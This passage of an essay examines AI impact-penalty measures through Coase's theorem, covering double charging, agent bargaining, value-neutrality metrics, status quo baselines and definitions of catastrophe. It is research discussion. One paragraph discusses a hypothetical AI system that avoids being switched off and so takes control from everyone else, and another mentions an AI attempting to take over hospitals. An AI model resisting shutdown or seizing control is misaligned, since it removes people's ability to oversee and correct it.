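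Charging each system £40 for the same £40 of damage gives each an accurate price for its own decision, even though the £80 total looks excessive. Removing the wall would prevent £40 of damage if the fires are burning, and stopping the fires would prevent the same damage if the wall is standing. Fennell credits an approach of this kind to the economist Robert Cooter, who called it "double responsibility at the margin".

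Splitting the charge is the obvious alternative. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes a central program that imposes a joint penalty on a group of systems, such as warehouse robots, and then divides it. The program estimates each robot's share of the blame from what would have happened if that robot had behaved differently. The table compares the full charge with an equal split, using invented values for the wall and the fires that leave out the effects of the smoke.

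| Value of wall | Value of fires | Best arrangement | If each system is charged £40 | If each system is charged £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £45 | Keep both, worth £55 after the smoke | Both continue | Both continue |
| £50 | £25 | Keep only the wall, worth £50 | Only the wall stays | Both continue, worth £35 |
| £30 | £35 | Keep only the fires, worth £35 | One stops, or both do | Both continue, worth £25 |

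The equal split makes the total charge equal the damage, but each system is then charged for only half of the harm it could prevent, so in the second and third rows both continue when one should stop.

The full charge works in the first two rows. In the third, each system should give way only if the other is going to continue. If they decide at the same moment and each expects the other to continue, both give way, and the two households lose both the wall and the fires to prevent smoke that either system could have prevented alone. This need not happen if the systems can observe each other, but whichever commits first can make the other give way. If the wall is already up and certain to stay, the fires go out, even though they were worth £5 more than the wall.

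Full charges can also make an agreement harmful. In the first row, both activities should continue, and two systems acting separately will continue them. But if the systems can make a deal, they will compare their joint returns. Continuing earns £95 and costs £80 in charges, which leaves £15. Putting out the fires leaves the £50 from the wall and no charges. They would therefore agree to put out the fires, with the wall's owner paying the other household, and the agreement would reduce real value by £5.

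Coase relied on bargaining instead of penalties. The man with the smoking chimneys suffers the £40 loss himself, so he would pay up to £40 to have the wall lowered, and the wall-builder gives up that payment by refusing. Both men therefore count the smoke as a cost, but nobody pays £80. The two penalties imitate this as long as the systems act separately and each can see what the other is doing. Once the systems can make deals, charging both the full amount counts the same damage twice.

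### Bargaining around a badly placed penalty

Bargaining could also correct the one-sided penalty in the courtyard. To avoid the £90 detour, the operator could offer the residents £60 a year to move the rack. They would be £20 better off, the operator would save £30, and no bicycles would fall.

A system that can only choose routes cannot make this offer, so it takes the detour for as long as the penalty lasts. The residents have no reason to suggest a deal either, because the detour already spares them. To reach a deal, the system would need authority to spend its owner's money and a penalty that decreases when the residents move the rack. The baseline could prevent that decrease. A rack against the far wall is a change from the starting state, so the system might be penalized for the move the residents agreed to make.

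Several writers expect AI agents to make such deals much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* examines agents that search, negotiate and buy things for people. In a thesis for a programme at the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) hopes agents will also check that everyone keeps to an agreement.

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that bargaining works when transaction costs are low. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) reviews laboratory studies in which experimenters make some participants "controllers", who may choose everyone's payoffs unless the others persuade them to do something else. In an experiment by Prudencio, the contracts came on average within 3% of the best result, whether the polluter or the victim held the right. However, his experiment ended with an ultimatum, and his players seem to have cared about fairness as well as money.

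Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, proved a similar result for agents that do not initially know what any action is worth. In their main example, an upstream firm's pollution reduces a downstream firm's profit. Suppose the upstream firm sells each unit for 10, making *q* units costs it q²/2, and each unit costs the downstream firm 4.

| Arrangement | Units made | Upstream firm | Downstream firm, compared with no pollution | Total |
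|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 10 | 50 | −40 | 10 |
| Upstream firm may pollute, and accepts 8 to produce less | 6 | 42 + 8 = 50 | −24 − 8 = −32 | 18 |
| Downstream firm may forbid pollution, and accepts 24 to allow some | 6 | 42 − 24 = 18 | −24 + 24 = 0 | 18 |

These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Scheid and colleagues proved. Without payments, an upstream agent that learns well settles on the action that suits it best. If that differs from the best joint choice, the combined losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the downstream agent learns. When the downstream agent can offer a payment for a particular action, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Scheid and colleagues say their method works whichever side holds the right.

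They describe the first arrangement as one without property rights, but the upstream firm pollutes freely in it, so the firm in effect already has the entitlement. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that Zuo has since extended the result to changing environments.

Language models have had more trouble. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had six models play a game in which two players cross a board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

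On some boards, only the red player can finish alone. Without a trade, the red player could score 70 and the blue player would score 0. If the blue player buys the one red chip it needs with two blue ones, the red player scores 75 and the blue player scores 65. The models did poorly on such unequal boards. Wyse and colleagues found that letting them negotiate contracts that the game enforced could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The contracts could not change the much stronger starting position that the experimenters had given one player.

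### Why bargaining agents still need rights

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Krier, is the most detailed proposal for AI agents that bargain over neighbourhood conflicts. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel fumes in their street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route and either pays the family and their neighbours or reroutes the truck.

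A deal can fail even when the parties can negotiate easily. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants to turn land belonging to 1,000 owners into a park. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, and the townspeople would pay a total of $10 million, so a sale would produce a gain of $2 million. The sale may still fail if enough owners demand more than $10,000, hoping to capture part of that gain.

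Krier suggests that owners could privately tell a bargaining club their lowest acceptable price, and the club would make a single offer on their behalf. He argues that exaggerating would not get anyone a higher payment, because every owner receives the same clearing price. That is true for most owners, but if every owner must agree, the highest stated minimum sets the price, and whoever states it can gain by exaggerating. Krier also proposes charging owners a fee based on the price they state, which would make exaggeration expensive.

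*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a harm that firms impose on one another by automating. An agent that bargains with a worker's employer on her behalf cannot address that harm. The firms could bargain with each other, but even if negotiation were free, each would have an incentive to break the agreement because it would gain by automating.

Krier accepts that agents also need a default position, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and calls the choice between them constitutional. In his street example, the truck's owner pays because residents have a right to clean air. If trucks had a right to use the street, the family would have to pay them to stay away. A poor family might be unable to afford that payment, even though it would have refused the same sum to let the fumes in if it had held the right.

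Agents could reveal this difference, but they could not decide which price should count. Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He also excludes some harms from bargaining, such as the release of a pathogen, which he thinks the state should forbid.

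## What is left of the claim to value-neutrality

Krier's agents would bargain from rights that courts and voters had chosen, and he doesn't present that choice as neutral. Many designers of impact measures did hope for neutrality, but the word has at least four meanings. The table applies each to an AI system that runs the confectioner's kitchen under an impact penalty.

| Meaning of "value-neutral" | What it requires in the kitchen | Does the penalty meet it? |
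|---|---|---|
| Independent of preference data | The designer can calculate the penalty without finding out what either man wants | Yes, if she uses relative reachability or AUP with random goals |
| Right under every reasonable allocation of entitlements | The verdict satisfies both someone who thinks the doctor is entitled to quiet and someone who thinks the confectioner is entitled to pound | No, because one of them will think the wrong man gave way |
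| Impartial | The penalty favours neither man | No, because it favours the man whom the baseline protects, or the one who controls the switch |
| Free of normative choices | The designer never has to decide what anyone ought to have | No, because she has to choose a baseline and a value for β |

Turner's requirements included independence from preference data. A measure can still meet this requirement if Coase's argument is right, since a designer can calculate a penalty on lost options without knowing who wants quiet.

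Coase's argument threatens the claims that side-effect measures are impartial and that they involve no normative choices. Few researchers make the second claim outright, but anyone who defends the inaction baseline as a plain fact about causes comes close to it. Beckers, Richens and their colleagues make neither claim, because their definitions rely on defaults that somebody has to justify.

A rule can be impartial even though one side loses. If the doctor and the confectioner tossed a coin, neither could complain of favouritism. A doctor who already had an injunction would still object, because the coin gives the confectioner's claim the same weight as his own.

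### Serving every goal equally

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to measure something like impartiality. He was sceptical of the usual purpose of impact measures. He argued that a penalty meant to make up for a badly written reward function has to capture basically everything people care about, and then it is hard to see what the penalty adds. He wanted to use similar mathematics to inspect a system's optimisation procedure, the part that works out how to achieve a goal, separately from the goal.

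His worry was that a system might serve some goals much better than others. Suppose it is excellent at raising profits, which are easy to specify, and mediocre at making a neighbourhood pleasant, which is not. People who mainly want profits would pull ahead of everyone else, even if the system obeyed all its users faithfully. Hubinger called a procedure value-neutral if giving it to people with different goals does not tend to advantage some of those goals over others. He measured this with

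neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y in Y}

Here Y is a set of goals, f(y) is what the procedure does when it serves goal *y*, and V_y is how well that satisfies *y*. The formula takes the standard deviation of how much each goal gains compared with doing nothing, so a score of 0 means every goal gains equally. AUP averages the sizes of similar changes, so a system that helped every goal by the same large amount would have a large impact by AUP's standard and still be perfectly neutral by Hubinger's.

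The choice of no-op also affects this measure. Suppose an assistant can start or stop the mortars and may work for either man. As before, the confectioner earns 60 with the mortars running and nothing without them, while the doctor earns 100 in quiet and 30 in noise.

| No-op | Gain if the assistant serves the confectioner | Gain if it serves the doctor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortars off | 60 | 0 | 30 |
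| Carry on as before | 0 | 70 | 35 |

The same assistant seems to favour the confectioner under one no-op and the doctor under the other. In each row, the man with nothing to gain already has what he wants. The formula also evaluates one goal at a time, so it doesn't show that the two men's goals conflict.

Hubinger assumed that the designer had put all the goals on a comparable scale. A participant in the discussion of his proposal pointed out that some goals are much easier to advance than others. Almost any competent procedure can increase the number of paperclips, but none can increase the number of perpetual motion machines, so every procedure would look biased. Rescaling might solve this, but whoever sets the scale makes a value judgment about how much quiet is equivalent to how much confectionery. Notes from a conversation with Hubinger describe the formula as a starting point for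 other researchers, not necessarily close to a final solution.

His account of what neutrality is for depends even more on the present state of the world. He wanted people's shares of resources to stay the same after everyone gained access to the procedure, and he suggested that an action has objective impact to the extent that it changes "which values have control over which resources". Both ideas came from work on "strategy-stealing", the hope that people with trustworthy AI systems can keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategies other AI systems use to gain it. According to the same notes, strategy-stealing originally meant maintaining a baseline distribution of resources, and Hubinger had moved somewhat towards maintaining a distribution of values.

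Suppose a landlord controls £9 million and his tenants together control £1 million. If an AI system doubles both amounts, the shares stay at 90% and 10%, so by this standard the system has had no impact. If the system moves £1 million from the landlord to the tenants, it has had an impact, whether it helped them win a lawsuit or rob him. The standard measures change from the present distribution and ignores how anyone acquired their share.

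The formula and the standard can also disagree. Doubling both fortunes produces gains of £9 million and £1 million, which the formula scores as biased even though the shares stay the same. Gains of £1 million each would score a perfect 0, but they would raise the tenants' share from 10% to about 17%. A designer who wants to serve everyone equally therefore has to choose between equal gains, which gradually raise the tenants' share, and unchanged shares, which keep the landlord nine times as rich as his tenants.

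One reader raised the case of a system that avoids being switched off. Avoiding shutdown is a standard example of high impact, but it helps a system achieve almost any goal, so the gains would hardly differ from one goal to another. Hubinger replied that he had been wavering between asking whether copies of a single AI system would serve some values better than others and asking whether an AI system could copy the strategies of all the other agents in the world. His remark about objective impact concerned how resources are distributed among all those agents. A system that escapes shutdown may treat all its possible goals alike and still take control away from everyone else.

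### Existing holdings as a neutral starting point

American constitutional lawyers have long argued about whether existing holdings are neutral. In *Lochner v New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that, according to Amar's *Against Lochner* (2018), prohibited contracts to work more than sixty hours a week as a baker. Lawyers often attribute the decision to the judges' belief in freedom of contract. Amar doubts this, because the same court accepted laws against gambling, prostitution and unsafe work in underground mines, even where competent adults had agreed to the conditions.

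Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, offered a different explanation in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*. According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the judges' main error was to see the market, as the common law had ordered it, as natural rather than constructed by law. They used that market as the baseline for judging state action, so any redistributive law looked like an intrusion. Pigou had made the same kind of mistake about the railway's right to scatter sparks.

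Sunstein's article is weak evidence of what the judges were thinking. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that the article "was not a work of legal history" and welcomed Bernstein's historical work, though he found it incomplete. His objection to the baseline does not depend on the judges' thinking, because common-law property is a legal construct whatever they believed.

In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), Sunstein called the general habit "status quo neutrality". People with this habit take what people now have as the baseline, including their property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences, so that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality" and any departure looks partisan. A starting-state baseline builds this habit into the measure, since the penalty is 0 for leaving everything alone and rises with each departure. Sunstein argued instead that a government must have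 a reason for everything it does, including leaving things as they are.

In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a review of the book, Bennett found that Sunstein also defended existing holdings rather eloquently. If the state protects what people have, their lives are more stable and they can plan and invest. This protection also gives them some independence from the whims of officials, which Sunstein considered a precondition of citizenship. Bennett could not see how this defense fit with Sunstein's demand for a fresh reason for every rule about property. He argued that if judges weigh each measure separately, many small infringements could together destroy the security that made property worth protecting.

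This is the best case for a baseline close to the status quo, and it may be even stronger for AI systems than for governments. If an assistant reconsidered before every action whether people deserved what they had, nobody could plan around it. Whoever wrote its theory of justice would also gain power over other people's property that no voter had granted.

But these are reasons for choosing the status quo, and they concern what is good for people. A designer who relies on them has made a normative choice and defended it, as Sunstein would ask, so she can no longer claim to be value-neutral. The reasons are also weaker when two settled expectations conflict, as the confectioner's and the doctor's did. And stability protects unjust holdings too. For example, an American slave owner in 1850 had planned and invested in reliance on the law, and he would also have called its sudden repeal disruptive.

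### Agreement about catastrophes

The strongest remaining defence of impact measures sets ordinary conflicts aside and relies on events that almost every allocation of entitlements condemns. The doctor and the confectioner disagree about the mortars, but both would object to an AI system that poisoned London's water supply. Coase, Epstein and Rothbard would object too, even though they assign rights in quite different ways. A designer who penalises such an event doesn't have to choose between the allocations that condemn it.

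This defence is compatible with Coase's argument. Calling the poisoning a harm still assumes that people have a right not to be poisoned, just as calling a punch an assault assumes rights over one's body. The designer can leave that right unstated because no reasonable person would dispute it.

She still has to make sure the formula detects the event. For example, if she recorded the starting state before the consulting room existed and the penalty counts only the doctor's lost earnings there, the system could burn the room down without any penalty.

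Marklund and colleagues' formal definition of catastrophe helps to show how far the agreement extends. They considered comparing a system's results with the best possible ones, but even a system that does a lot of good falls short of those. The worst possible results are also an unsuitable reference, because they are what a capable, malicious system would aim for, whereas the paper is concerned with systems that cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing something else. They therefore added a second reference value to their baseline of not deploying the agent. This "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events unconnected with what the designer wants.

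They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city, and something then fills each of a billion cells at random with one of 440 kinds of block. The buildings and parks would almost certainly be gone. But the result would almost certainly not be the player's worst nightmare either, such as a city where every structure looks like a giant spider, so it would be much better than the worst case.

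On their definition, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

where V∅ is the baseline value, V⊥ is the orthogonal value and η is a number between 0 and 1. When η is 1, the system has lost everything that separates the baseline from an unrelated course of events. When η is close to 0, it has done only slightly worse than if nobody had deployed it.

In a small simulated grid, Marklund and colleagues calculated a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. About 4.1 of the baseline value came from the good state the world was already in, and the other 3.7 from improvements that people would go on making. A system that froze the grid as it found it would therefore score 4.1 and be about 0.47-catastrophic. Under a starting-state baseline, the same system would incur no penalty.

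Marklund and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean catastrophic from the designer's perspective. They add that almost anyone would agree that some outcomes are catastrophic, such as losing everything that human activity has built up over history. This is very plausible when η is near 1. Even someone whom the present world treats terribly has reason to fear a random rearrangement of it, because the rearranged world would probably have no breathable air.

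The agreement weakens as η falls. Suppose the designer were a slave owner in 1850, and a system brought about emancipation. The result might fall below the baseline by his preferences and count as 0.05-catastrophic, but the people it freed would think it far better than the baseline. The definition measures how large a loss is under one set of preferences, but doesn't determine whose preferences to use.

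The choice of whose losses count can matter even when the losses are large. Marklund and colleagues compare the danger from AI to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals even though nobody intends to hurt them. Most legal systems give those animals no entitlement to the forest. Catastrophes for humans may count as harms under almost every allocation of entitlements, but only because almost every allocation gives humans rights.

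Catastrophes may also arrive gradually. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought a disaster would more likely come from a world that changed faster and faster until people could no longer understand or steer it. He asked in what sense this would have more objective impact than the behaviour people had wanted. If he is right, a penalty that applies only to sudden and enormous changes could miss the disaster, while one strict enough to catch each small step would also apply to ordinary conflicts, on which people disagree.

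### A cure that costs people their jobs

A system that avoids every catastrophe may still be of little use. In 2019 Rohin Shah, who had worked on inferring preferences from the state of a room, argued that three properties of an impact measure are hard to combine:

- **Objectivity:** it does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents any catastrophic outcome.
- **Usefulness:** it leaves the system able to do useful things.

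He thought most impact measures aimed for objectivity and safety, and he expected that achieving both would make them much less useful.

Suppose an AI system could develop a cheap drug that cures kidney failure. The drug would free 100,000 patients from dialysis and put 5,000 dialysis technicians out of work. The technicians have a serious interest in keeping their jobs, but few people would say they are entitled to block the cure.

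If the penalty depends on the size of the change, setting it high enough to prevent any change this large leaves patients ill and protects the technicians' jobs, which no court would do. Setting it low enough to allow the cure may also allow a harmful change of the same size, such as a price-fixing scheme that denies dialysis to the same 100,000 patients. To allow only the cure, the designer needs a measure that distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and such a measure would not be objective.

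AUP does better in this case because it measures changes in the system's own power. A system that develops the drug and then hands over the formula might gain little lasting power, so the penalty could be small even though the benefit is enormous. AUP might also distinguish the cure from an attempt to take over the hospitals. But it leaves out effects on the technicians, so in practice it lets the system override their interests. That may be the right result, but the measure provides no support for the view that society owes them compensation or retraining.

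Turner described a different trade-off, with low confidence. He thought an impact measure might manage only two of three things: allowing large effects, working without a ready-made description of what the world contains, and assuming little or nothing about human values. He expected AUP to allow small good effects without either the description or assumptions about human values. He thought that a system with a suitable description might achieve large benefits even if its designers assumed little about human preferences. Another participant in the discussion said he would be surprised if that were true.

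Turner also warned against concluding too quickly that safe behaviour requires information about values. He argued that building an AI system that does only small things should not require a full specification of what people care about. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks objectivity and usefulness can never go together. For instance, a system could suggest one molecule at a time and leave people to test it, approve the drug and decide what to do for the technicians. But Turner's argument answers Shah only for modest tasks, and in this example the people who approve the drug decide about entitlements.

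Another researcher, Wei Dai, thought that a system whose only safeguard was AUP could still do damage short of a catastrophe, so he did not think anyone could safely use it even for an ordinary goal such as inventing a better widget. He thought it would have to be kept for reducing the very largest risks, where some lesser damage might be acceptable.

Krakovna doubted that independence from preference data was worth insisting on. She expected a measure with no information about values to respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and she suspected that no measure could be both useful and truly value-agnostic. She wanted designing the measure to be easier than teaching a system human values in general. A designer could, for instance, choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on the system to generalise from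 them. In the kidney drug case, the designer would then have to decide whether to include the technicians' wish to keep their jobs.
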